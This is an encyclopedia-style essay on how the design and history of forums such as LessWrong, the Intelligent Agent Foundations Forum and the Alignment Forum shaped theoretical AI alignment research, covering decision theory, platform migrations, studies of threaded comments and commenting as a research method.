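# How the design of online research forums shaped theoretical alignment work

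## Theoretical alignment work and the sites where it was discussed

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of this work is experimental, with researchers training and testing models. Theoretical alignment work is the conceptual and mathematical part, which uses definitions, proofs, thought experiments and arguments to study AI systems in general, including ones nobody has built. Much of it first appeared as posts and comments on mailing lists and web forums, especially LessWrong, a public discussion site that opened in 2009, and the Alignment Forum, a selective site that opened in 2018. Journal papers followed later, if at all. Readers on these sites vote on posts and comments, replies appear beneath the comments they answer, and some of the sites let only certain people post. It is hard to establish whether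 these features changed the research, because largely the same people, with the same interests and backers, used the different sites.

Agent foundations, a strand of the work that runs through most of this history, studies idealised agents rather than actual programs. It was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, divides the design of reliable agents into four problems: how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has neither proved nor refuted, and how it can trust a successor that reasons better than it does.

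### An agent that others can predict

The problem of choice is the easiest to state. Its classic form is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which an agent must choose between taking only an opaque box and taking both that box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. She has already left when the agent chooses.

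Causal decision theory recommends the act that causes the best outcome, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so taking both is better whatever *p* is. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, which makes it worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

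Despite that result, the evidential theory does badly in other cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The evidential theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, and so gives up a pleasure without lowering the risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares want a rule that takes one box and also smokes. Under their rule, the agent considers which output of its own decision procedure would be best, given that an accurate predictor has in effect run the same procedure and a lesion has not. Defenders of causal theory reply that Newcomb's predictor merely rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards a predicted act, however the person reasons, and that anybody is free to take one box. No experiment can decide between these positions. People settle such questions by arguing, if they settle them at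 all, so it is at least plausible that the place where they argue matters more here than in a laboratory science.

This is rather far-fetched for a human being, but less so for software, which other people can copy and read. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine a program that trades on the stock market and a blackmailer who has its source code. The blackmailer has built a virus that will cost the program and the blackmailer at least $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million within a day, and will release it only if confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, causal decision theory recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The blackmailer can predict this, and so releases the virus. A program that had committed to refusing, whatever it later observed, would never have received the demand.

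Updateless decision theory combines two ideas: an agent should pick a policy before taking its observations into account, and it should treat every copy or accurate model of a program as bound to give the same output. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein had no fully satisfactory mathematics for the second idea. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), part of the difficulty is that whoever states a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and can try out different agents in the gap this leaves. An agent inside the world can't view the problem from outside in this way.

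Soares and Fallenstein cite a LessWrong post by Wei Dai, an independent researcher, as "Dai (2009)" for updateless decision theory. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI published *Embedded Agency* as a series of Alignment Forum posts starting in October 2018, some months before it became a preprint.

### Why the work went to forums

Academic venues published some work on the subject. Philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem in print for decades, and the AGI-2015 conference accepted a version of Soares and Fallenstein's paper. But no venue served the field as a whole. In *An Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) describe work that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but has little chance at a machine learning conference because it does not improve a score on an accepted benchmark. They also say that existing venues have no suitable pool of reviewers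 for some kinds of work. Because they were founding a journal, they had a strong incentive to overstate the gap. Still, *The Alignment Journal* began only in 2026, when it invited selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

There were also few jobs, and hardly any were at universities. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI with ten full-time equivalents in agent foundations and marks the entry as closed in 2024; its figure for all of technical AI safety in 2025 is 604. A forum suited people in this position because the work needed only text and equations, publication was immediate, and anyone could register on LessWrong.

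The sites grew out of one another. A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, split the mailing list SL4 (short for "Shock Level 4") off from Extropians, an older futurist list, to discuss the most startling technologies. Most of the dates below come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* and *Timeline of decision theory*.

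| Opened | Venue | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | everything-list | Wei Dai's mailing list on the view that all possible worlds are real |
| February 2000 | SL4 | Yudkowsky's moderated mailing list on advanced AI and other extreme technology |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias | Group blog on errors of judgement, with the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky as main writers |
| March 2009 (test version in February) | LessWrong | Public forum with nested comments and votes |
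| By April 2010 | decision-theory-workshop | Private mailing list |
| November 2014 (to outside contributors, March 2015) | Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) | MIRI's technical forum |
| September 2017 (open beta) | LessWrong, rebuilt | The same forum on new software, with its first full-time developers |
| October 2018 (beta in July) | Alignment Forum | Selective forum that shares code, database and accounts with LessWrong; replaced IAFF |

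### The features, and how they could reach the research

A *thread* is a comment and the replies nested beneath it, so several arguments can continue separately under one post. *Karma* is the score that votes give to a post or comment, and also the running total for its author. The Alignment Forum keeps a second score, *Alignment Forum karma*, which reflects the votes of its members. A *member* may post there without review. Members and administrators can also make a LessWrong post or comment appear on the Alignment Forum, which is called *promotion*. Everything on the Alignment Forum appears on LessWrong automatically, and Habryka explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that non-members could reply to it there.

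The people who ran these sites expected design to matter. When LessWrong's test version went up in February 2009, the announcement's list of things to watch included "what happens to the tone of comments once threading and voting is enabled". Design might also affect the research itself, in three ways.

The design of a forum can affect, among other things, which questions people take up. Rules can do this explicitly. When IAFF began taking outside contributions, Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* listed subjects drawn from MIRI's agenda and others that moderators might close down, including general machine learning, general mathematical logic and "non-technical philosophizing". Voting has a subtler influence. A LessWrong user complained in *Open Thread October 2009* that karma had become a "popularity indicator" and that one-line comments of agreement collected large scores.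 That is one person's complaint, but if writers like being voted up, and readers vote up what they already believe, then familiar questions gain an advantage over awkward ones. The timing of posts can also affect attention. On the day the Alignment Forum's beta opened, participants in a MIRI summer programme all posted their write-ups at once, and readers replied that so many posts together were hard to digest and that each would have drawn more discussion if the organisers had spaced them out.

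Design may also affect who stays. In the comments on *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, a LessWrong user objected to "explicit status stratification", meaning the special marks and votes that only approved people would get. Another commenter, who relied heavily on mathematical notation, reported that a copied formula stayed linked to its original, so that editing one silently changed the other. That bug would slow down a mathematician but not affect someone who writes only prose. Neither complaint is evidence that anyone left, and the developers answered the reports about notation with workarounds and promised fixes. But the complaints do show that the same software can suit one kind of researcher and frustrate another.

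Forum design also affects how an argument ends. A journal editor accepts or rejects a paper, but a thread has no editor and stops when people stop replying. A later reader may take the silence, or the score, for a verdict. In a follow-up on their journal's policies, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, the organisers called feedback on forums "extremely uneven and illegible", with deep expert review often lacking for all but the most popular work. If they are right, an error in an unpopular post can survive because nobody qualified read it. This would also affect the other two routes, since an author who gets no replies has a reason to leave and take a set of questions with them.

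### What else could explain the same history

None of this shows that forum design affected theoretical alignment work. The shape of the field has at least four other possible explanations, and an explanation based on karma or threads has to be more convincing than all of them.

The most obvious explanation other than forum design is that the founders got the work they were interested in. According to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky despaired of the reasoning on SL4 and turned to teaching the thinking skills that AI safety research would need, with the aim of finding and training researchers. Some of LessWrong's early users came from SL4. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) describes IAFF as a forum for the problems "outlined in MIRI's technical agenda", so one would expect it to be full of those problems whatever software it used. Timelines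 Wiki traces a precursor of Dai's theory to a message on everything-list in January 1999, and a recognisable early version to another in March 2006, three years before LessWrong existed. The August 2009 post and the February 2010 fix, which made the theory choose among whole policies instead of single actions, therefore continued work that had begun on an email list without voting.

Funding may also have shaped theoretical alignment work. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the early organisations. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite "strong reservations about the technical research", and $3.75 million in 2017. People paid to work on agent foundations will write about agent foundations wherever they post. Employers' publication policies matter too. Near the end of 2018, shortly after the Alignment Forum opened, MIRI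 announced that it would keep its research private by default. If there were fewer MIRI posts on the forum in 2019, one would have to account for this policy before attributing the drop to the forum's design.

The field was also so small that chance events looked like trends. Many of IAFF's first users already knew one another from a closed email group on decision theory or from LessWrong. If two or three such people change jobs, the number of posts drops even if nothing is wrong with the site. According to the LessWrong Wiki, many core writers left LessWrong around 2013 for similar reasons: a growing in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area, other projects, and their own blogs.

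Self-selection is the subtlest rival explanation, because it biases the testimony. In *Forum participation as a research strategy*, Wei Dai reports that his best ideas came from taking part in lists and forums, and he recommends commenting as a way to do research. He says it exposes gaps in one's knowledge and brings together half-formed ideas from different threads. But he also says that commenting feels more like play than work to him, and that he may be an "extreme outlier" in this. Forums attract people who enjoy arguing in writing, and those people then report that arguing in writing is productive. The testimony omits people who think best at a whiteboard, because they write no posts and nobody asks them.

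### Evidence that could tell them apart

Nobody assigned researchers to forums at random, so the next best evidence for the effects of forum design comes from the few recorded cases where the design varied while the people, their interests and their funding stayed roughly the same.

In April 2010 Gary Drescher posted a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can simulate its predictor, to the private decision-theory list. Vladimir Slepnev published the same problem on LessWrong in May 2011, and some of the same people took part in both discussions. If the public thread drew in newcomers or solutions that the list had missed, that would count in favour of openness, and the founders' interests could not explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the list had a year's head start.

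A change to a single feature on a single site would be a cleaner test. LessWrong's administrators switched off downvoting in December 2016, but activity on the site was already declining, which makes the effect hard to isolate. The 2017 rebuilding is even less suitable, because new software and a full-time staff arrived together. The two scores that Alignment Forum posts have carried since 2018 are more promising. Members and the wider public vote on the same text, so the author's talent and the funder's taste cannot explain a difference between the scores. An analyst could ask which score better predicted the ideas that researchers went on to use, but would have to separate out members' votes, which the main score also includes.

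The rival explanations also lead to predictions. If founders' interests drove the work, its topics should follow the founders from site to site and change little when the software changes. If money drove it, output should rise and fall with grants. If the field's small size is the explanation, most swings should trace back to a handful of named people. Self-selection is the hardest to test, because it requires evidence from people who tried the forums and gave up, or who started commenting reluctantly and found that it helped. Comparisons with other disciplines can help test all four explanations. Physicists and mathematicians have also posted unreviewed papers and worked in open comment threads, but with university posts, established journals and different founders. An effect that appears there as well is much harder to attribute to the peculiarities of one small community.

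## Moving from one platform to the next

People doing theoretical alignment work moved their public discussion four times between 2006 and 2018. Each move changed the software, the rules about who could post and the range of subjects all at once, so it is hard to attribute what followed to any one of them.

### From mailing lists to LessWrong

Two disappointments led Yudkowsky to plan to find and train researchers. According to LessWrong's own history page, he failed to teach SL4's subscribers Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, and then made less progress than he had hoped when he worked on AI safety himself.

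A group blog suited this plan better than a mailing list. Any subscriber to a list can start a topic, whereas Overcoming Bias had a roster of authors (21 on an early snapshot cited by Timelines Wiki) and everyone else commented. The authors could write long essays for readers to follow in order. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in posts on the blog how abruptly AI might overtake people, and MIRI later turned the exchange into an ebook. The SL4 messages stayed in the list's archive, so someone who discovered the blog in 2007 would have missed the earlier arguments unless somebody linked to them.

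According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the next move came after the topics on Overcoming Bias had broadened. In 2009 Yudkowsky left for a new community blog, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own. LessWrong's test version held no old posts, but the administrators later copied over both posts and comments. Under riceissa's *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* (2017), a reader asked how a site founded in 2009 could have older comments. The copying matters when counting LessWrong comments by date, because the earliest ones come from a blog without votes or nested replies.

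According to Timelines Wiki's list of events it has yet to cover, LessWrong at first banned discussion of the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name at the time) and "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals are good for people. The ban can't have stayed strict for long, since Dai posted updateless decision theory there that August.

### A separate forum for agent foundations

By 2010 the researchers could discuss decision theory on a private email list or on LessWrong. Outsiders could not find the list or learn from it. They could find LessWrong, but academics whom MIRI sent there wondered why the decision theory posts shared a site with conversations about polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. (Yudkowsky was publishing a novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction at the time.) According to *Welcome, new contributors!*, MIRI wanted IAFF to support "high-quality mathematical collaboration"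 while staying visible to newcomers, who could join it directly.

IAFF started with new writing instead of an archive. At the public launch, MIRI listed eight posts by six people. Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of MIRI's research agenda, wrote three of the posts. Older results reached the forum through digests. Within four days of the launch, Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had each written one, with links to work on the forum and elsewhere. One digest covered updateless decision theory, and another covered *corrigibility*, the problem of designing an AI that lets its developers correct it.

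Sources disagree about when IAFF started. The forum ran privately from November 2014 and opened to the public on 18 March 2015, which fits MIRI's remark at the launch that it had been active for "several months". EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates it to "around 2015". But in October 2018, more than three and a half years after the public launch, Habryka wrote that MIRI had built and maintained IAFF "for the past two years", which would put its start in 2016. The launch announcement is better evidence because MIRI wrote it at the time, and Habryka's "two years" was probably a loose phrase.

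The rules about subjects changed. Decision theory, logical uncertainty, corrigibility and value learning (how a machine could find out what people want) were on topic. Human rationality, effective altruism, existential risk and futurism, which together made up much of LessWrong, were off topic unless an author applied them directly to something more relevant. The first version of the rules also excluded "anything that cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically".

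A reader objected that this clause might rule out the work of finding a formulation, such as going through informal examples to isolate a principle. The reader also warned of "cargo cult formalization", meaning notation that looks like mathematics but serves none of its purposes. The organisers replaced the clause with a ban on "non-technical philosophizing". The reader had a good point, because Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion were stories before anyone had a formalism for them. A rule requiring the mathematics first would have excluded the stage at which people notice that a theory gives the wrong answer.

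Another exclusion caused more trouble. The first version put "recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning" off topic, and one reader replied that a safety forum with such a rule was an ivory tower and that he would not take part. He argued that theory and engineering usually advance together, and that results about agents with unlimited computing power may have no bearing on the patchwork of techniques in a real system. A researcher working with MIRI answered that the problem is easier with unlimited computing power, so anyone who can't solve that version will have little to say about the practical one. The researcher added that an argument about whether deep learning could learn human values would be welcome, but a report on how well it did at standard tasks would not. The organisers made a small concession, changing "recent advances" to "general advances". This is at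 least a recorded case of someone declining to join because of a rule, but it doesn't show how many machine learning researchers stayed away without comment.

### LessWrong empties

LessWrong was meanwhile losing its writers, though the date the decline began depends on the measure. riceissa found from Google Analytics data that visits had been falling since early 2012. According to *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), which a member of the site's later team wrote using its database, most measures of activity peaked around 2011, held steady or declined slowly until 2015, and fell steeply from 2015 to 2017. The two accounts are compatible if readers began to leave before writers did.

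LessWrong's history page gives a peak of "over 15,000 pageviews a day", but riceissa's total of 52.2 million pageviews between February 2009 and January 2017 averages about 18,000 a day, so the peak must have been a good deal higher. More importantly, pageviews are almost no guide to alignment research. The most viewed post was "Don't Get Offended", which people apparently found by typing those words into Google. "How to Be Happy" and "How to Beat Procrastination" came next, and none of the top twenty was a technical post on decision theory.

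Contributor numbers are a better guide. A user quoted in the December 2015 post *LessWrong 2.0* counted only seven people who had earned more than 100 karma in the previous 30 days. Earning 58 was enough to make the top-fifteen list.

*LessWrong 2.0* offers two explanations for the site's decline that have little to do with software. The first is that the site was a "booster rocket" that had brought MIRI funding and publicity, and Yudkowsky could now do research instead of writing to attract support. The second is that people had said most of what they had to say about rationality by 2012 and did not know what belonged on the site after that. They posted less, so fewer people visited, which left even less reason to post.

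Neglect made things worse. LessWrong ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code from 2008, and a programmer who tried to add a small feature gave up after several hours, with an estimated ten to fifteen more needed. Moderators could ban an account that abused votes but could not undo its votes. By the end of 2015, closing the site was a serious option, and *LessWrong 2.0* leaned "heavily" towards keeping it only as an archive.

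IAFF opened just as LessWrong's traffic began to fall steeply, but it probably did not cause the decline. Traffic had already been falling for three years, and IAFF had only a handful of authors. Still, losing those few authors may have mattered more to theoretical alignment work than losing thousands of people who wanted help with procrastination.

### Salamon's case for a single conversation

In November 2016, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran reasoning workshops, tried to reverse the decline. In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, Salamon (2016) argued that people working on AI safety and related problems had to think "accumulatively", each building on what others had established. She said this required a single conversation in which people could answer one another, use shared terms and build on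 arguments the group already accepted as probably valid. It also required a common set of posts that each person could assume the others had read.

Salamon's point about errors is the part of her argument most directly relevant to research. When everybody reads the same site, an author who ignores a published objection can expect someone to point this out. When people write on separate blogs and Facebook pages, the author may never see the objection, and readers of the new piece may not know it exists. She described the result as a series of non sequiturs in place of arguments and replies.

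The post drew 365 comments. Ryan Carey agreed with the aim but thought writers had good reasons to stay away, and he listed four:

- Posts on LessWrong looked worse than posts on newer platforms such as Medium.
- Fewer people shared them.
- The comments were harsher than elsewhere.
- Academics in machine learning and policy thought less of work that appeared there.

Salamon agreed that the first problem was simply a defect. She was less worried about sharing, because she thought most posts benefited from a quiet, stable readership that already knew the background. She thought some of the harshness was avoidable and some was useful criticism that people could learn to value. She called the academics' low regard a bad sign, but would not compromise the conversation to win them over, and suggested publishing the same work elsewhere too. MIRI had given this low regard as one of its reasons for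 building IAFF, so the single site Salamon wanted would have had to take back the subjects that MIRI had moved away.

Others blamed the way the site was set up. One commenter complained that nobody knew who owned it or had authority over it. The same person said it should have collected links to work published anywhere, but authors had to publish on LessWrong to get a discussion there, and this "cost us Robin Hanson on day 1". Several people proposed giving one person full authority and settled on a moderator who went by Vaniver.

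### Why a divided readership can fail

Carey called the situation a tragedy of the commons because more people would post on LessWrong if they knew that others would. *Critical mass* is the usual name for the number of participants a site needs to sustain itself.

Suppose 200 people are interested in agent foundations, each has a 2% chance of writing a useful reply to any post they see, and authors keep writing only if their posts get an average of at least three useful replies. If all 200 use one site, a post gets an average of 200 × 0.02 = 4 useful replies, so authors keep writing. If they split evenly between two sites and read only their own, the average falls to 100 × 0.02 = 2, and authors on both sites stop writing even though everyone is as interested and able as before.

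Errors in proofs are also more likely to be missed when readers are split between two sites. Suppose only five people can spot the mistake in a certain kind of proof, and each has a 30% chance of reading a given post on a site they use. If all five use the same site, the chance that at least one reads the post is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If three use one site and two use the other, the chance falls to 66% for a post on the first and 51% for a post on the second.

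The same arithmetic can favour a specialist forum. If the 100 people on the second site reply at a rate of 4%, because they don't have to search for the mathematics among unrelated posts, each post gets four replies again. In effect, MIRI was counting on a higher reply rate when it opened IAFF, while Salamon was worried about the number of readers. Readers who follow both sites also reduce the loss. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and in a field with so few qualified people, the answer could easily depend on which site two or three of them used.

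Reviving the site also required a critical mass of writers, because even a willing writer who returned alone would get no replies and leave again. Carey therefore suggested a list of bloggers who would each agree to come back if enough others did, and another commenter proposed emailing everyone once the list reached 200 names. Sarah Constantin, Paul Christiano and others posted again that winter without a formal agreement. Traffic rose, but riceissa found the increase small compared with the decline since 2012.

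### Arbital

Carey's other suggestions were to pay for new software or to wait for Arbital. Arbital, a start-up built partly to Yudkowsky's specifications, combined an encyclopedia, a blog and a system for debates. After Salamon's post, its team offered it as the replacement. According to *Arbital as single conversational locus*, what people learn in an argument on an ordinary discussion site stays in their heads, and a newcomer must either read the whole argument or find someone to summarise it. The proposed remedy was a searchable network of explanations joined to discussion pages. Arbital told prospective users that they could vote on individual claims and propose comments on these pages.

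Arbital failed within about two years. The team first tried to collect intuitive explanations of mathematics but could not find enough people to write them. It then tried debates, with no more success. One of the developers recalled that people were enthusiastic about a debate platform because they imagined somebody else writing the content while they dropped in to read and perhaps leave a comment. The team also disagreed about the approach and moved slowly. Users complained that Arbital had stayed invitation-only throughout. Their complaint was reasonable, because a site that needs many contributors and admits few will have trouble reaching critical mass whatever its features.

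Arbital also delayed work on LessWrong, which Habryka later said he had put off for months because he vaguely expected Arbital to solve the same problems. But Yudkowsky wrote many articles on alignment for Arbital, and in February 2025 LessWrong's team imported Arbital's pages into their own site.

### LessWrong rebuilt, and the end of IAFF

Habryka's team rebuilt LessWrong in 2017 with $90,000 in donations, $80,000 of it from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Old accounts carried over but their passwords did not, and the team believes that many returning users registered again. *Data Analysis of LW* reports that the number of people posting each month recovered to about 75% of its historical level. The number commenting stayed far below its former level. The median post was about 1,000 words long, twice the median on the old site.

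The recovery can't be credited to the software alone. At the team's request, Yudkowsky began publishing a new book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, on the site in October 2017, five weeks after the open beta began. The turning point in the graphs falls in September and October, too close to both events to separate their effects.

The Alignment Forum replaced IAFF the next year. IAFF's operators and the LessWrong team explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that IAFF was difficult to maintain, that newcomers found it hard to get started there, and that agent foundations was only "one particular paradigm" among several whose researchers should talk to one another. The reader who called IAFF an ivory tower in 2015 had made a similar complaint about scope.

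This move was the most careful. The developers ran a closed test and then an open one before the launch on 29 October. Habryka's team worked with MIRI to import everything from IAFF and redirect the old web addresses, so that links in existing papers and posts would still work. Contributors received emails about what would happen to their writing. Posts also appeared on LessWrong, so specialists gained their own forum and kept the larger readership.

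The move made work less convenient for mathematicians, at least for a while. On IAFF, the source of a post was plain text with formulas marked by dollar signs. One contributor would write in a separate mathematical editor, paste the result into the forum, and later copy large parts of it into a paper. The new editor stored each formula as an object that had to be copied individually, and users could not search inside formulas. The developers soon added a plain-text mode that accepted mathematical notation, so the change probably caused only irritation and a few lost hours.

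The move's effect on the research is harder to determine. MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* lists six recent forum posts, and only one, on measuring an AI's impact on its surroundings, falls outside decision theory and the study of idealised reasoning. Most of the others would have suited IAFF. Because MIRI chose the posts, the list probably understates the forum's variety, but it suggests that people around MIRI kept the same interests after the rules became less restrictive.

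In November 2018, a long-standing user commented under *History of LessWrong*, a set of graphs of the site's activity, that it was "really strange" that alignment posts drew so few comments compared with the old decision theory posts, when many more people must now be working on alignment. A member of the LessWrong team replied that the median number of comments per post had risen slightly since the relaunch, and that people now used the site differently. Alignment posts may have drawn few comments partly because they were longer and more finished, which left readers less to add. The field had also split into specialities, so someone who could argue with every decision theory post in 2010 might have had nothing to say about half the alignment posts in 2018.

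### After 2018

Less than four weeks after the Alignment Forum launched, MIRI announced its policy of keeping research private by default. Nate Soares, its executive director, gave two main reasons: ideas that clarify how AI systems work might also help people build more powerful ones, and researchers would think more freely if they did not have to judge each idea's safety or write it up for outsiders as they went along.

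The policy hurt the forum that MIRI had just helped to create. Outsiders can't correct results they have never seen, and by the arithmetic above, the silence of a few experts can matter more than that of a hundred readers. But agent foundations research continued to appear in public. Scott Garrabrant published two substantial frameworks on the Alignment Forum, Cartesian frames in 2020 and finite factored sets in 2021. The policy mostly affected a newer line of MIRI research, which outsiders knew little about to begin with.

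Other people were moving their discussions out of public view, though no policy required it. In January 2019 Dai asked on LessWrong why so much discussion was taking place in private Google Docs. These documents are attractive because an author can show a half-finished argument to a few chosen readers and get comments on particular sentences, with no public score and no strangers. But the comments usually stay in the document, so the published post looks as if nobody had objected to it, and newcomers cannot learn from the objections.

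Laboratories also had their own outlets. When the Alignment Forum launched, its organisers already counted the OpenAI blog and the DeepMind Safety Research blog among the places that published alignment work. As the companies hired more safety researchers, more of the field's output appeared as papers on the preprint server arXiv and articles on company sites, and much of the immediate reaction appeared on social media. By 2025 Anthropic had a separate blog for its alignment researchers. Most of this work is experimental, so it reflects growth outside the forums more than theorists leaving them.

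By 2026 theoretical work no longer had a single home of the kind Salamon wanted. MIRI's agent foundations group had closed in 2024, and *The Alignment Journal* was offering theorists formal peer review. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were still running, and researchers often posted summaries there with links to papers or company articles, so that readers could discuss them in one place. This was close to what LessWrong's critics had asked for in 2016, a site that collected links and let strong writers keep their own sites.

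## Doing research in comment threads

LessWrong indents each reply beneath the comment it answers, so a reader can follow one argument and skip the others. Each comment also has its own web address, so people can link directly to it years later.

A flat list shows comments in order of arrival. If ten people comment between a question and its answer, the reader has to work out which comment the answer responds to. Menéame, a Spanish site where users post and discuss news stories, used to deal with this by starting each reply with the number of the comment it answered. Aragón, Gómez and Kaltenbrunner (2017), in *To Thread or Not to Thread*, use the term "co-text loss" for a reader's failure to find the earlier message needed to understand a reply.

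In an email chain, the writer quotes the passage in question and answers underneath, and the message goes to every subscriber, interested or not. In live chat, both people are present and usually answering the last message, so they don't need to quote or indent. LessWrong notifies commenters when someone replies to them, but other readers have to subscribe or check back.

The comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai's August 2009 post on updateless decision theory, split into separate conversations that a flat list would have interleaved. One reader asked how anybody was supposed to discuss Yudkowsky's "timeless" decision theory, an earlier rival, when he had not published it. Dai asked whether two AIs that could not read each other's code would cooperate. Beneath that question, another reader worked through what an AI should do if a predictor had acted before the programmer started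 work.

Some programmers dislike branching comments. *Discussions*, a post on the blog Coding Horror, approvingly quotes the view that branching is "very logical to a programmer's mind" but unlike real conversation. Six years later, *Web Discussions* added that the vast majority of discussion sites more than ten years old were flat. But Reddit, whose code LessWrong borrowed, was already a very large exception. The survival of a format on hobby forums is also weak evidence about its use for research.

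### Two sites that switched to threads

Better evidence comes from sites that switched from flat lists to threads while their users stayed the same, as The Guardian did in late 2012. In *Guardian comment system changes* (2012), an insider recalls saying that threaded comments would come only "over my dead body". The insider changed their mind because of the response button the newspaper had added a year earlier. Many readers vowed never to use it, but within about a month, about 40% of comments were replies.

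In *Threading is Sticky* (2017), Budak, Garrett and colleagues analysed 1.25 million comments by 84,135 people in five sections of the newspaper. For most measures, they fitted one trend to the 50 days before the change and another to the 50 days after. The environment section switched on 29 October and the other four on 22 November, so an outside event is less likely to have produced the results, but the study had no comparison group that never switched.

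Before the switch to threading, replies made up about 38% of comments. Afterward, that share rose by roughly one percentage point every four days. The share of first-time commenters who commented again within 30 days fell from about 22% to 20% in the first month of threading, when regular users were complaining loudly about the new design, and then rose to 24%. Much of the increase came from newcomers being more likely to get an answer. Threading had no detectable effect on civility, but moderators had been deleting fewer than 3% of comments, so there was little room for improvement.

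The surprise was that people answered each other back less. To measure this, draw an arrow from each person to everyone they replied to. *Reciprocity* is the share of arrows that have a partner pointing the other way. If Ana replies to Ben, Ben replies to Ana and Carla replies to Ana, two of the three arrows have a partner, so *r* = 2/3. Some arrows would pair up even if people replied at random, and the corrected measure allows for this:

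ρ = (*r* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

Here *d* is the number of arrows divided by the number of possible arrows. At the Guardian, ρ dropped from about 0.38 to 0.31 as soon as the site introduced threading.

Reciprocity rose at Menéame after the site switched from a flat to a nested comment display. Aragón and colleagues collected 5.4 million comments on 72,005 front-page stories from 2011 to 2015 and used a statistical test to find the month with the sharpest break in reciprocity. That month was January 2015, when the site made the switch. Reciprocity (ρ) jumped by about 0.02 that month and then climbed faster than before.

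Aragón and colleagues also modeled which comment a new reply attaches to. The model gives extra weight to the original story, recent comments, comments with many replies, and comments that answer the person now writing. After the switch, that last weight rose most sharply, and comments went on attracting replies for longer.

The difference in design probably explains some of the disagreement. The Guardian indented replies only one level and hid all but the first few, so a reply to a new comment was more likely to be seen than one that continued an exchange. Menéame showed every reply at every depth. Budak and colleagues favour this explanation but could not rule out differences between the countries or the kinds of site. LessWrong also nests replies deeply, so Menéame is the closer comparison.

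Neither study measured whether anybody reasoned better, and comments on the news are very different from discussions of decision theory. At most, they show that deep threads encourage people to continue an exchange and that replies bring newcomers back. Aragón and colleagues also warn that in threaded discussions, a new contribution unconnected to the existing arguments becomes harder to see. In an older laboratory test they cite, a threaded chat was more coherent, but participants preferred the flat version.

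### Commenting as a research method

In *Forum participation as a research strategy*, Dai admits he is somewhat embarrassed to tell people that an "independent researcher" mostly comments on other people's posts. He defends the practice by describing how it benefits the commenter, and says that whether forums are a good way for a whole field to communicate is a separate question.

For Wei Dai, the first benefit of commenting is that it takes little willpower. Posts take more, and he sometimes writes a comment when he should be writing a post. He thinks other people might find commenting easier with practice. He has had plenty of practice himself, and *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows him on mailing lists from 1994.

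Noticing a gap in his knowledge also gives Dai a reason to fill it, since he doesn't want to ask a stupid question. Commenting keeps him up to date as well. He had not been following Stuart Armstrong's work on counterfactual oracles, question-answering AIs that earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer. A contest on the subject made him want to take part, so he read the latest posts.

Dai sometimes finds that an argument he wrote against one post applies much more widely, and he then expands it into a post of his own. He cites updateless decision theory as an idea that came from combining other people's partial ideas. Arguing with colleagues also teaches him what they already believe, which helps when he has something new to explain. Dai suggests that organisations could pay people to comment, though he knew of none that did.

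A commenter broadly agreed but pointed out that in many fields ideas are plentiful and the useful work is showing that one of them is viable, which often takes far more solitary effort than anyone puts into a comment. People could argue on a forum about a city's population, the commenter wrote, or somebody could carry out a census. Researchers can likewise debate whether a change to a machine learning model would help it learn faster, or they can build the model and find out. The commenter still favoured forums for alignment, because the field seemed to be shorter of ideas than of papers.

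Dai replied that he had not meant the advice for everyone, and that limit seems right. Agent foundations had little data to collect in 2019, so time spent arguing held back its research less than it would have in an experimental field. But a proof can also require weeks of working alone, and nothing in Dai's list replaces that. Another participant in the discussion worried that online activity can acquire "a veneer of productivity" without textbooks and structured notes behind it.

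The critic's other objection was that long exchanges may bring two researchers to agreement but leave a transcript of little use to anyone else. Dai answered that people could write up the result afterwards, and that conventional research often leaves no public record of how a disagreement ended. The critic accepted the last point but noted that a paper usually contains the answer to the disputed question, because new evidence normally settles it.

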